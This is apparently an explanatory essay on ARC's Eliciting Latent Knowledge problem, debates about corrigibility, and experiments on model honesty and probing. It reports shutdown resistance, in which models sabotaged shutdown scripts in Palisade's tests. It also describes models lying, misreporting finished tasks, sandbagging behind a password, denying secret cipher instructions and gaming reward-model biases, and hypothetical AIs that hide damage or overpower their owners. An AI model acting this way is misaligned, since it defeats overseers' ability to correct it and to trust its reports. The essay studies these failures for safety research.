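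Models like this are learned optimisers, meaning that they do some searching, planning or learning of their own while they run. Suppose the SmartVault's predictor trains a small model to quickly simulate an unfamiliar machine in the room. The small model may then contain information that the rest of the predictor lacks. To answer questions about the machine, the reporter has to find a second reporter for the small model by solving a miniature version of ELK.

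The reporter could instead train the second reporter to answer as a human would. ARC had to do a lot of research to see why that was a mistake, and a model whose only goal is to reduce its training error has no reason to do the same. In another of ARC's examples, the predictor plans its calculations on a scratchpad and writes a program there. That program could acquire knowledge too, so people would have to look for hidden facts in both the model that does the planning and the program.

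ARC had three rough ideas for such cases:

- People could use imitative generalisation to locate the inner learner and apply ELK to it themselves.
- They could ask the AI for a "certificate", meaning evidence that an answer is good. For example, it might show that the answer came from the fastest reporter that answers a wide range of questions well.
- Or they could do nothing special and hope that a good enough method for the outer model would also shape the inner one.

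Christiano and colleagues wrote that they had "very little idea how hard" ELK would be for learned optimisers. It might be straightforward once they had solved ontology identification (matching an AI's concepts to human ones), or it might contain most of the difficulty. They suggested that their techniques might be close to solving ontology identification, and that most of the remaining difficulty might come from learned optimisation. If so, most of the report is about the easier part of its central problem. ARC defended this focus by saying that it could not tell what an inner learner should do before it knew what the outer one should do.

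### Two hopes for doing without a solution

Many people are optimistic about alignment without a worst-case solution to ELK, and Christiano and colleagues thought they were implicitly relying on one of two hopes.

One hope is that ELK will turn out to be easy, even for arbitrarily intelligent AIs. Models trained on questions people can answer might also answer harder ones honestly, or interpretability researchers might find another way to learn what the models know.

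The other hope is that weaker AIs will be enough, even if ELK is hard for superintelligent ones. People would train the weaker AIs with debate or recursive reward modelling, on work broken into pieces people can follow. These AIs would then help make the world safer, perhaps by solving alignment themselves.

Everyone ARC had met who expected ELK to be a real problem also wanted it solved. If it were never solved, people might watch their AIs build a complicated factory in Tanzania and have no idea whether it would make tiny drones to kill everyone. They would have to trust the AIs anyway or keep adding sensors.

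The factory example is the best argument for treating ELK as necessary. It assumes only that people let AIs make important decisions whose basic consequences people can't check, so it doesn't depend on the cake plan. But it doesn't rule out either hope. If ELK is easy in practice, it isn't a bottleneck, and if weaker AIs can solve it, people don't need to solve it first. ARC claimed that a solution would remove the need to rely on hope, which would matter most if AI progressed quickly or people failed to coordinate.

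ARC also expected the search to help optimists even if it failed. People counting on ELK to be easy would learn which failures to test for, and would have other training methods ready if the usual ones failed. Those relying on weaker AIs would learn how far they could trust debate, and when it was unsafe to train an AI on a task based only on its results.

### What the report set aside

Christiano and colleagues believed that ELK might contain "all the 'real meat'" of alignment, but they described it as a narrow slice of the subject. They left out many of the problems that other theorists worked on:

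- how complicated human values are, and whether they are even consistent;
- what powerful optimisers have an incentive to do;
- what "agency" and "corrigibility" mean;
- how to make AIs optimise less aggressively, and how to deal with Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once somebody optimises for it;
- how to design an AI that reasons well about philosophy;
- how an AI should reason about things that might have happened but didn't, and what theory of decisions it should follow;
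- what "honesty" means, or what it means to really understand what a model is doing.

ARC expected some of these problems to come up again. It argued that it is hard to solve a problem, or even say what a solution should do, before a concrete situation requires one. Christiano also had separate reasons to expect less trouble with corrigibility.

### How much of the plan ARC had shown

Each of the other steps in the cake plan has a gap that ELK would not fill.

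The search for instructions depends on imitative generalisation, which the report calls even more speculative than debate or amplification. Putting knowledge into a form people can use may take many more resources than letting a network use it directly. If it does, the safe AI will fall behind Cakey, and the plan will fail ARC's test of competitiveness.

To score futures well, people have to notice when something has gone wrong, and narrow elicitation doesn't cover subtle manipulation. In ARC's example, a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world picks a ten-second advert to show somebody. Five years later, the viewer decides to devote their time to making paperclips. The viewer can look back and find nothing wrong, so they can't train the AI to warn them about adverts like this.

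ARC's tentative answer is to compare many possible futures. The viewer might have seen any of a large number of adverts, and in almost all the other cases they would have thought the paperclips a bad outcome, so the one unusual conclusion is suspect. But an unusual conclusion can also be right. If most mixtures of gases would slowly drive people mad, the people who breathed ordinary air would be the exceptions, and averaging would favour the mad majority. The AI would have to recognise that humans are adapted to ordinary air.

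These comparisons also require the AI to say what would have happened if it or somebody else had acted differently. Christiano and colleagues had set this kind of reasoning aside as a separate problem, although their plan depends on it. They thought it "fairly plausible" that the problem would remain open even after somebody solved narrow ELK.

The last step still leaves room for deceptive alignment. So ARC's claim that much of the difficulty lies in ELK is an informed guess about three other steps that ARC had only sketched. The report says the ideas are rough and likely to change.

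Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that ARC had misidentified the main difficulty. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), he argued that the hard part is a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training but its alignment does not. Human technology advanced through culture rather than genes, and an AI's new abilities might likewise come from something other than gradient descent, in which case a reporter's training could not cover them. He also expected the AI's concepts to become too strange for the reporter to interpret. A reporter able to interpret them might need abilities that only an AI past the turn would have.

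Christiano replied that the reporter learns alongside the model, rather than being a separate AI trying to decode an alien mind. After each small step of training, it has only a small change to keep up with. He had also considered other ways for an AI to gain abilities, such as learning by trial and error after deployment. Some raised real problems, but none seemed fatal. He asked for a specific description of what an AI might be thinking that would make ELK fail.

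His point about small steps doesn't settle the matter, because a predictor might develop a completely new way of forecasting. ARC itself had turned down contest entries that updated a reporter gradually for that reason. Soares's worry includes this kind of change, though nobody knows how often it happens in real networks.

Another critic objected to the demand for concrete examples, arguing that if the hardest part of alignment is stating the problem clearly, researchers who tackle only the parts they can already state may never reach it. Christiano answered that existing methods all fail for reasons people can describe, so he saw no pattern of failures that pointed to a deeper obstacle. He compared his critics to someone telling a cryptographer not to bother defending against a known attack because security in general is hard.

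## Why was corrigibility expected to be easier?

ARC does not seem to have published any argument that corrigibility is easier than ELK. The expectation is an inference from what Christiano wrote under his own name between 2017 and 2022, and from the ELK report, which sets aside the meaning of "corrigibility". Christiano thought that an AI that sought its overseers' approval would accept correction without any special design, and that a nearly corrigible AI would help its overseers make it fully corrigible. By 2022 he also thought that corrigibility and ELK probably shared their main difficulties, and that these were clearer in ELK. So he expected corrigibility to be easier mainly in the sense that solving ELK would leave little of it to solve.

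### An agent that wants approval

In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) described a corrigible AI as one that helps people find out whether they built the right AI, fix their mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing, and keep control of their resources. This is much broader than the behaviour other researchers had often discussed, such as respecting an off switch. Christiano credited the concept to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

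An AI with almost any goal has a reason to resist correction, because it will achieve less of that goal if somebody changes the goal or switches the AI off. For example, a waterworks AI whose goal is to produce as much clean water as possible has a reason to keep engineers from shutting it down. Some researchers had tried to remove this incentive by balancing what the AI gains from staying on against what it gains from stopping.

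Christiano proposed building an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences. In one version, the agent predicts how happy the overseer would be with each possible action and picks the one with the highest prediction. When the overseer presses the off button, the agent predicts that she would be unhappy if it kept running, so it stops without needing a separate rule about off buttons.

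He expected these predictions to be easy. An AI doesn't need a detailed understanding of human values to predict that people want the off button to work, or that they don't want to be lied to. He also argued that judging whether a plan would mislead somebody is easier than inventing a plan that would. A more capable AI should make fewer mistakes in these predictions, and developers could test how well weaker AIs made them long before building a dangerous one.

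An AI that shares its overseers' long-term goals, and accepts correction only because correction serves those goals, would be less reliable. Even a small difference in values could turn it against them. For example, if it cared slightly more about water purity than the city does, it would have a reason to stop the engineers from lowering the chlorine dose.

In an online discussion in 2018, Christiano described the difficulty of learning corrigibility in terms of how much bigger a model must be to behave corrigibly on every input as well as do its job. He hoped the answer was "not much", but had no measurement or proof.

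### The basin of attraction

Christiano's argument that near misses would repair themselves has four steps:

1. Training gives the AI a slightly wrong idea of what its overseers want.
2. Even with the wrong idea, the AI can tell that its overseers would like the idea to become more accurate.
3. It acts on their wishes, so it helps them find its errors and lets them make changes. If it designs a successor, it tries to give the successor the overseers' preferences and not a copy of its own.
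4. Many different starting points therefore lead towards the same result, much as rain falling anywhere in a valley runs down to the same river.

Christiano described corrigibility as a "broad basin of attraction". Developers would only have to get an AI's values close enough to right on the first attempt for the AI to help with the rest. He compared the usual picture of alignment to walking along a balance beam, where any slip is fatal, and his own to walking along the bottom of a ravine.

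The weakest point of the argument is that it applies only to an AI that is already in the basin of corrigibility. Christiano conceded that an AI that learned corrigible reasoning in training might lose it on unusual inputs. A deceptively aligned model is outside the basin from the start. He claimed that a model inside the basin would not drift gradually into betrayal, so developers could treat betrayal as a distinct event and try to rule it out. They might search for inputs that trigger it, check the model's behaviour over whole ranges of inputs at once, or look inside the network for a plan to betray them.

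These arguments were informal. Christiano warned at the start of *Corrigibility* that it was rambling, and he gave roughly even odds that anyone could state in advance a clean concept of corrigibility that was also important for analysing AI systems. He didn't think developers needed one. In the 2018 discussion he made the same point about agency, saying that someone can design a sail without a complete definition of wind.

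### Asking an AI what it is trying to do

The basin argument assumes that overseers can see what needs correcting. Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, used a story to explain why this is difficult. An ageing billionaire who is writing his will asks his valet for the family photo albums. He won't have time to look through them all, so the valet can change who inherits by putting flattering pictures of one grandnephew on top. This is plainly manipulation, and an AI could learn to avoid it from examples.

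Next, the billionaire decides to leave his money to charity and asks the valet what makes a charity good. His own ideas are vague, so the valet could get him to care most about administrative costs, animals or his own community, and each of these would fit something he already believes. Armstrong argued that nobody can say which answer is corrigible without first working out what the billionaire really values. Once that is known, the AI can simply respect those values, and corrigibility adds little. A list of forbidden techniques would not help, because a capable enough AI might change anyone's mind in a single pleasant conversation.

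Christiano replied in the comments that the AI's purpose matters more than its technique. Suppose an AI is talking to him and secretly trying to make him value something. He asks, "What are you trying to achieve in this conversation?" If the AI admits what it is doing, he tells it that he doesn't want that kind of influence, and it changes its behaviour. If it lies, he can ask related questions and look for contradictions. To survive enough questioning, the AI would need an elaborate set of consistent lies, which is a much more blatant failure than the original manipulation.

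The basin argument depends on the AI answering questions honestly. An overseer can correct an AI that admits its purpose, but will approve of one that lies well enough to seem harmless, so Christiano's questions help only if someone can detect the lie.

An AI might not even need to lie. Armstrong suggested that an AI helping to write the will could truthfully say it was trying to let the billionaire write it as well as he could, as its programming required, without revealing anything about the photographs. He thought researchers might be able to solve the problem of getting accurate and informative answers, and was more hopeful about that than about defining corrigibility.

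Wei Dai, another participant, described an honest AI that offers to discuss a moral question, presents the arguments on both sides, and answers everything the user asks. But it gives too much weight to certain kinds of argument, and it is very good at explaining them. The user ends up with a mistaken belief and has no lie to discover. The AI has moved the basin by changing the user's values, and because it now answers to those new values, nothing corrects either of them.

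Christiano agreed that the basin could move. He wanted an AI that tried to help people change their minds in the ways they wanted to, and he considered protection against honest moral mistakes a separate, lower-priority problem. That answers Dai if the question is what "corrigibility" should cover. But it means a corrigible AI could leave people with values they would once have rejected, even if nobody intended it.

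### The broken vase

Christiano returned to the subject in a 2022 comment, after ARC had published its report. He imagined an AI breaking a valuable vase while cleaning somebody's house, and compared four things it might do next. He gave a similar list for an AI ordered to turn itself off.

| | After breaking the vase | After an order to turn off | The owner's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It tells the owner | It turns off and shuts down the other systems it started | Good |
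| 2 | It clears up and says nothing | It turns off but leaves the other systems running | Worse |
| 3 | It hides the damage badly | It tries to stay on and avoid a low rating, but fails | Worse still |
| 4 | It buys a matching vase and lies convincingly | It stays on and overpowers the owner | As good as the first, or better |

The ratings fall from the first row to the third, then jump in the fourth because the owner either doesn't know what happened or can no longer object. High-scoring behaviour therefore forms two groups, with low-scoring behaviour between them. Christiano thought this gap made corrigibility a natural category. The exact line between the groups doesn't matter, since hardly any high-scoring behaviour lies near it. A model that already predicted human ratings well might need to learn little more to tell the groups apart.

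But a model can be easy to classify and still be hard to train into the right group. One reader asked how a gap of bad ratings would keep a powerful AI on the safe side. Christiano had already said he didn't expect the gap to do this reliably. Developers might hope that small training steps would never carry a model across it, but he didn't think that hope was robust.

The first and fourth rows also repeat the SmartVault problem. An AI that reports the broken vase and one that replaces it perfectly get the same score, just as the direct translator and the human simulator do. Christiano wrote that "honestly tell me what's going on" seemed close to the core of corrigibility, and that lying about tampered sensors seemed to be its central failure. He guessed that researchers should usually just work on ELK, because the main difficulties were probably similar and ELK made it much clearer what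 a solution should do.

This is the most direct explanation he gave for preferring ELK, and he offered it as a guess. It is more persuasive for the vase than for the off switch, because an owner can act after learning that the vase is a replacement but not after her AI has overpowered her. Honesty helps with shutdown only if the AI reveals its intentions early enough, or if people use its answers to reject the plan before it acts.

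### Is deference unnatural?

Christiano guessed that Yudkowsky saw corrigibility differently, as more tied up with agency itself. Yudkowsky had argued in 2018 that deference is "anti-natural" for a mind, meaning that most ways of thinking well lead away from it. He agreed that corrigibility probably has a core simpler than the whole of human values, but doubted that anyone could find it by training a model on labelled examples.

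Yudkowsky compared corrigibility to believing that 51 is prime, when it is 3 × 17. A superintelligence could in principle hold this one false belief forever, work around all its consequences, and be brilliant at everything else. But training is very unlikely to produce such a mind, because everything else it learns about arithmetic conflicts with the belief. He thought a capable agent's reasoning about what to do would conflict with deference in the same way.

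Yudkowsky also asked readers to imagine deferring to aliens who eat babies. Someone raised from childhood to obey them might do it, but he doubted that the obedience would last if that person became far more intelligent, understood exactly how the aliens worked, and could rewrite their own mind. Humans show how far a mind can drift from the process that made it, since natural selection favoured whatever helped people pass on their genes, yet people who understand this don't treat it as an instruction.

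Christiano replied that Yudkowsky had misunderstood his plan. Overseers would keep training the AI on the situations it actually met, rather than training deference in easy situations and hoping it survived in hard ones. Earlier AIs would help them, under the delegation scheme Christiano favoured at the time. He added that the AI only had to avoid catastrophic actions, and could leave a wide margin around them, so it did not need to copy human judgements exactly.

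Christiano compared scalable alignment to a library of encryption software. Getting the library to work takes a lot of effort, but once it does, people can respond to faster computers by using longer keys, without inventing anything new. He put the chance that alignment would scale like this at more than one in three, and thought Yudkowsky put it at less than 10%.

The reply works only if overseers can judge what the AI does in each new situation. When they can't, further training may reward the replacement vase. Yudkowsky's argument is also incomplete, because the comparison with 51 holds only if deference contradicts what a capable mind learns. Wanting to do what somebody else wants doesn't contradict any fact about the world the way a false belief about arithmetic does. His stronger point is that training might not produce the motive developers were aiming for, even if that motive would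 be coherent.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, agrees with much of Christiano's view, including the basin of attraction. But he doesn't expect corrigibility to appear by itself in an AI that learns to satisfy people's immediate preferences, and he thinks developers should train for it directly and for nothing else. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) applies this idea to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots.

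Harms argues that corrigibility should be an AI's only goal because any other goal would compete with it. An AI that also wants to improve the world has a reason to resist any correction that would make the world worse by its own standards. An AI that wants only to be corrigible has no other goal to protect. Harms thinks this makes corrigibility very unusual, because an agent with almost any other goal defends that goal against change. For example, an AI that wanted 60% paperclips and 40% staples would not want to lose its interest in staples.

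In Harms's account, a corrigible agent asked for coffee makes sure that the request is for plain black coffee, that the cup won't burn anyone, and that nobody will mind if it takes the coffee, and then does as it was told. If the people in charge of it ask for a biological weapon, it checks several times that they understand the consequences, and then builds the weapon. Harms thinks misuse is probably the greatest flaw in his proposal. He accepts it because he thinks people are better placed to control who gives the orders than to write down human values without a mistake.

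He would start by training a model to predict text or video, then reward it for acting like the corrigible agent in a set of examples. Researchers would slowly introduce new situations, look for the first signs of resistance, and train them away before making the model more capable. Later, the model would suggest tests to run on copies of itself.

Wiblin, introducing an interview with Harms, reported that essentially no empirical work had followed, with no benchmarks, training runs or papers testing the idea. It is therefore unclear whether training a model on one goal leaves it with only that goal. Rewarding a model for giving up power could give it the goal of giving up power, or it could teach it to recognize when its trainers want to see it do so.

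### The faults that tests miss

Harms and Christiano both rely on people finding and fixing faults. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Gillen (2025) argued that this process would quickly remove every fault people could detect and then stop, leaving the most dangerous faults in place.

He asks readers to imagine building a new kind of cargo ship. The builders can test it as often as they like, but only on a lake. They soon fix the leaks and the poor handling. The customer needs a ship that will survive an ocean storm after ten years of rust, and the lake can't produce such a storm. To prepare for one, the builders have to calculate how large the waves could be and how fast the bolts will wear, because they can't learn either from more tests on the lake.

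Early progress can mislead developers. Suppose an AI has 100 faults, of which tests can detect 80, and each round of testing removes half of the detectable faults that remain. The total falls from 100 to 60, then to 40, 30 and 25. The developers see rapid improvement, but the 20 faults that tests can't detect will remain, and the developers have no way of knowing how many there are.

An AI's weaknesses may not show until it has helped run ten large research projects, made approved improvements to itself, and thought hard about why it does what it does. Gillen uses examples from human psychology to show what might change along the way. Someone may follow habits that please their parents until they examine those habits and reject them. Someone else may try to satisfy an imagined mentor, then learn the mentor's blind spots well enough to do things the mentor would object to but never notice.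 An AI with a similar weakness would pass every early test without pretending, because nothing would yet have exposed the weakness. Retraining could make matters worse if it removed the visible behaviour but left the cause.

The best reply came from a commenter who suggested that an AI might notice partway through such a change that its motives were shifting, and warn people while it still wanted their help. Gillen agreed that this could happen when the change was gradual, for example as an AI slowly came to know more than its overseer, but he expected many other changes to happen almost as soon as the AI turned its attention to them. Another participant answered that people often take years to break a habit they have already rejected, and tend to lose a religious faith in stages, with doubts long before the end.

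Nobody in the exchange could say how quickly such changes would happen in an AI. Gillen was nearly certain that corrigibility would not survive them, but he based this on imagining possible designs and judging how many could fail unnoticed. His shipbuilding comparison supports a weaker conclusion, that passing tests is poor evidence of how something will behave in conditions nobody can test.

That conclusion favours ARC's choice of problem. Gillen distinguishes trying to understand why an AI would stay corrigible from trying to make it corrigible by repeatedly fixing problems, and he puts ELK in the first group. If he is right, Christiano's basin argument is a weak reason to expect corrigibility to be easy, but the worst-case approach to ELK is a sensible response to that weakness.

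### Models that resist shutdown

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, tested shutdown directly in 2025. Its researchers gave language models a series of simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, each model received a message warning that the computer would shut down if the model asked for the next problem. The model could allow the shutdown, or disable the shutdown script and carry on.

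The researchers ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the script to finish the problems. The highest rate of sabotage was 97%, even with an explicit instruction not to interfere. The wording made a large difference, and so did the position of the instruction. Models obeyed it less often when it appeared in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing instructions.

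Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind used a version of the same test to look for the cause. When they told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 completely stopped sabotaging it. Those models had apparently been choosing between two instructions rather than trying to survive.

Christiano had used the off button as his example of a preference that is easy to predict, and these models got it wrong in a very simple setting. The result counts against the expectation that ordinary training reliably produces corrigible behaviour. It is weaker evidence against Christiano's argument, which concerns an agent that does whatever its overseer would most approve of, whereas developers had trained these models heavily to complete tasks. The clearer instruction also worked at once, which is what the basin argument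 implies for models that are nearly corrigible. But Gillen would expect the same, since a simple test could reveal this fault.

The basin argument predicts that a model would help people correct it. Both experiments measured only whether models resisted a shutdown.

A model that pointed out its own tendency to disable shutdown scripts would be doing what Christiano expected of a nearly corrigible AI, while one that tried to hide the tendency would be outside the basin of attraction around corrigibility.

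## Why seek a worst-case solution when honesty can be tested in real models?

ARC answers that a method can pass every test people are able to run and still fail on the first model that knows more than its testers. Christiano still wanted experiments on honesty and proposed one in 2021, before ARC published its report. Other researchers have since run many. They have made dishonest models much more honest with simple training, but also found that a lie detector trained on some kinds of lies often misses other kinds. In each experiment, somebody had to know the right answers to mark the results. So the hard case of ELK, in which no human can check the answer, remains untested, though some experiments imitate it.

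### Why ARC did not wait for experiments

Christiano and colleagues sought a worst-case solution mainly because they feared that an alignment method that works for AI of roughly human ability might fail soon after AI passed that level, before anyone could develop a replacement. Suppose a power company has its engineers look for mistakes in every plan its AI produces. This works while the engineers can follow the plans, but it would fail if next year's model made plans that none of them could follow. The company couldn't foresee that failure from its long record of successful checks.

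Experiments might not give a warning either. The failures ARC worries about depend on a model knowing things that people don't, and the models of 2021 were too weak to show some of these failures. By the time a model was strong enough for a good experiment, there might be little time left to use the result, especially if AI was progressing fast.

Speed was another reason to work on paper. According to Cold Takes' *AI alignment research links*, an outside account, ARC chose its strict standard partly so that its researchers could reject ideas quickly and expect some progress every day.

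Aiming for a worst-case solution also narrows the search. A huge number of methods might usually work, and choosing between any two of them may take an experiment. Requiring a method to always work rules out most candidates at once. Christiano and colleagues even thought a worst-case method might be easier to design than a practical one, because they could study very simple examples instead of messy real networks. But this helps only if a worst-case method exists.

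Many machine-learning researchers told ARC they distrusted theoretical alignment work because it lacked good feedback and was only loosely connected to real dangers. ARC shared many of these concerns, but answered that its rounds of proposals and counterexamples did provide feedback, because its researchers could usually make an idea precise when they needed to and counted it as a failure when they couldn't. This answers only part of the objection, since the rounds can show that a method fails on some imaginable network but not whether anyone will ever train that network.

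### What the standard can miss

ARC admits that its approach can miss strategies that exploit structure in real networks, and this drawback could be large. Suppose every network people train happens to record in the same simple way whether a sentence is true. Researchers could build a small tool to read that record, and it would work on every real model. ARC would have to reject the tool, because it is easy to imagine a network that records truth differently. ARC concedes in its report that getting an honest answer is fairly straightforward if a single neuron tracks whether the diamond is in the room. The problem is hard when "diamond" corresponds to a very complicated pattern in the network.

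In 2021, Christiano gave a 50% chance that a worst-case solution was possible and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change ARC's picture of the problem. The report also expressed optimism about making significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem was hard. The authors had first thought that the core difficulty was finding any training score that favoured the direct translator over the human simulator. Several of their penalties then seemed to handle the simplest version of that difficulty, so they were no longer sure there was a fundamental obstacle.

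The hope for 2022 was too optimistic. By the time Mark Xu gave his estimate of one in three, ARC had found neither a solution nor a clear reason why there couldn't be one. Xu's estimate was lower than Christiano's 50%, but the two men may have disagreed from the start, so the difference doesn't necessarily show that confidence fell.

### Christiano's experiment

Christiano's *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021) proposes testing the simplest hope for ELK, which is that a model trained to answer honestly where people can check will also answer honestly where they can't.

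His main example is a model such as GPT-3, which has learned to predict text in English and French. To predict French well, it has to pick up the grammar, the meanings of words and the tone of a passage. Researchers pretend they can check only the first two, with a grammar book and a dictionary. They train the model to answer English questions about grammar and meaning, then ask it about tone, for example whether an author sounds angry or sad. Bilingual speakers mark the answers.

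| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses this knowledge to predict text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Researchers train it to give plausible answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Researchers train it to give accurate answers | Yes | Yes | No |

The model already uses tone to predict the next word, so if it answers questions about tone badly, the fault is probably in how it reports its knowledge rather than in the knowledge itself. Ordinary tests of how well a model handles new material don't separate these two kinds of fault.

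Christiano guessed that training on two categories would not be enough for good answers in the third. He was more hopeful about the version in the middle row of the table, which also rewards plausible answers about tone. Someone who can't judge the tone of a French sentence can still see that a dictionary definition doesn't answer whether the author is sad. Researchers could also ask about the same expression in several sentences and penalise inconsistent answers. With enough of these checks, only models that give truthful answers or very convincing false ones would pass, and giving truthful answers might be easier to learn. He put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%.

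He wanted only three to five categories, though models usually learn better from thousands of varied examples, because he thought the real problem would have only a few big jumps in difficulty. People can answer some questions quickly and others with careful thought. On harder ones, even careful people make mistakes that a very thorough analysis would catch. People never get the hardest questions right, so a model would have to stay honest on those without having been trained on any of them.

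A sceptic commenting on the proposal put the chance of a negative result at over 80%, arguing that plausibility checks would still allow models ranging from completely honest to coherent but often wrong, and that nothing would steer training towards the honest ones. Christiano replied that staying coherent under every question a person can think of takes a lot of work, so there might not be many coherent models that are often wrong. Both agreed that a negative result would count against the hope that honesty spreads by itself, but not against debate and similar methods, in which AI helps people to check answers.

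A good result from existing models would not have satisfied Christiano, because he didn't expect a model like GPT-3 to learn a general policy of telling people what they want to hear, which is the failure that ELK is about. If existing models generalised well, he would conclude that this failure was the main remaining reason for pessimism. He also worried that honest answers about French resemble text the model has already read, which would make honesty unusually easy to learn. A better test would be commentary on the computer game StarCraft from a model that had learned the game without reading anything about it.

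*New paper shows truthfulness and instruction-following don't generalize by default* describes a direct test of the question on reward models, which score the answers of other models. The results were discouraging. Models trained to judge replies to ordinary instructions, such as a request for a healthy grocery list, did badly on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They gave higher scores to answers that sounded like text from the internet. People know the right answers to these questions, so this is not the hard case. An empirical researcher would look for better training data. For ARC, this failure is more mundane than the human simulator and is the kind Christiano expected to see first.

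### Searching for truth without labels

If nobody can label the hard questions, researchers can try to do without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for truth in a network's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes a text. They used a property of truth that anyone can check without knowing the answer, which is that a clear statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method has four steps:

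1. Take a yes–no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Run both versions through the network and record the activations. Subtract the average for all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the answer word itself doesn't stand out.
3. Use a probe, a small formula with adjustable weights, to turn the activations into a probability that each version is true. Call these p₊ for "Yes" and p₋ for "No".
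4. Adjust the probe's weights to make the following as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The left-hand term is large when the two probabilities don't add up to 1, and the right-hand term is large when the probe gives neither version a low probability. If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, the terms are 0.01 and 0.04, for a total of 0.05. If it gives 0.5 to both versions, the probabilities add up to 1, but the right-hand term is 0.25. The probe is never given the correct answer or the answer the model would have given.

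Burns and colleagues tried this on six models and ten sets of questions on subjects such as the sentiment of film reviews and common sense. They left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on most of the same material. For the other five, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%.

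They also tried to make the models give wrong answers by starting each prompt with several wrongly answered questions. Most of the models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was early evidence that a network can represent the right answer while outputting a wrong one, and that a simple tool can sometimes find the right one. EleutherAI, an AI research group, based its own ELK project on this method.

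People knew the answers to all of these questions, so the experiment could not show what the probe would output when they didn't. The formula also doesn't determine which of the probe's two outputs means "true". Burns and colleagues chose the reading that scored higher, which requires knowing the correct answers, though they described a method that in principle doesn't need them.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

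Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the formula doesn't single out knowledge. Suppose half of the questions end with the word "banana" and the other half with "shed". A probe could give the "Yes" version a probability of 1 and the "No" version 0 whenever it finds "banana", and do the reverse whenever it finds "shed". Its two probabilities always add up to 1 and are never near 0.5, so it gets a perfect score of zero without learning which answers are correct. The same construction works for any yes–no property of a question.

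The proof shows that bad probes exist, but it doesn't show that training produces them. To test whether it does, the researchers randomly added "banana" or "shed" to prompts about film reviews and gave the prompts to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They trained the probe 50 times from different random starting points. Its accuracy on whether the reviews were positive fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and in a substantial number of runs it perfectly sorted the prompts by which of the two words they contained.

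No real set of questions ends like that, so they tried more natural prompts. They told the model that Alice was an expert on film reviews and that everyone copied her answers, then added a randomly chosen opinion from her to each review. The probe learned to report what Alice thought instead of whether the review was positive. In a subtler version, they described Alice's general outlook once and never stated her opinion of any particular text. On the texts about companies, almost half of the probes still learned her opinion.

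*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the weakness to an assumption in the original method. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, the answer word, and the method assumes that the next most prominent difference will be knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues add that the consistency formula may have contributed little to the method's performance. A standard statistical technique that ignores consistency and finds the direction in which the activations vary most did about 97–98% as well in the original experiments.

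A probe that reports Alice's opinion is close to a small human simulator. ARC had already warned in its report that someone looking for a neuron that means "there is a diamond" might find one that means "a human thinks there is a diamond". ARC also suspected that a bad reporter could always pass consistency checks, since otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods without labels to have the same trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

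This is the best experimental support for ARC's way of working, since a counterexample on paper led to a failure in real networks. But the researchers added the distractions deliberately, and the probes still did well with ordinary prompts. An empirical researcher could reasonably keep using probes and add a check for Alice. ARC would conclude that consistency alone does not identify the truth, and that nobody can list every such distraction in advance.

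### Models that lie

Current models do sometimes say things they have good reason to know are false. OpenAI's o3, for example, has claimed to have finished tasks that it had not done. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, gathered five settings in which a model often lies, meaning that it says something it believes is false:

- Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model made by Anthropic, plays a role that encourages lying, such as a campaign worker talking to a voter.
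- The same model gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user seems to want to hurt somebody.
- After special training, a model solves maths problems well only if the prompt contains a password.
- Another model follows secret instructions written in a simple cipher, and denies that there are any.
- The last has a hidden goal, which is to exploit the known biases of the systems that score its answers. It adds chocolate to recipes where chocolate doesn't belong, for example, and invents other reasons when someone asks why.

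To imitate ELK, the researchers trained only on unrelated material, without any labels or examples from these settings. They adapted the cipher setting from earlier work on eliciting secrets. In it, an overseer who can't read the cipher can't tell whether the model's denial is true. But the model must know what the instruction says, because it obeys it.

Teaching models to confess worked best. The researchers wrote about 10,000 prompts that told a model to deceive people, for instance by playing down dangerous faults in their cars. They trained the model on honest replies to users who asked whether it had deceptive instructions or whether its earlier advice had been honest. Across the five settings, honest answers rose from 27% to 52%, and a prompt demanding complete honesty brought them to 65%. When asked about a line of scrambled letters in one test, the model correctly reported an instruction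 to treat each moment like high drama.

Results varied widely around the average. Honesty reached about 80% or more in three settings, but the model with the hidden goal remained the hardest to improve. Confession training made it honest 36% of the time, compared with 10% for prompting alone. The researchers weren't sure how well the model understood its own goal, so they didn't know how high its score could go.

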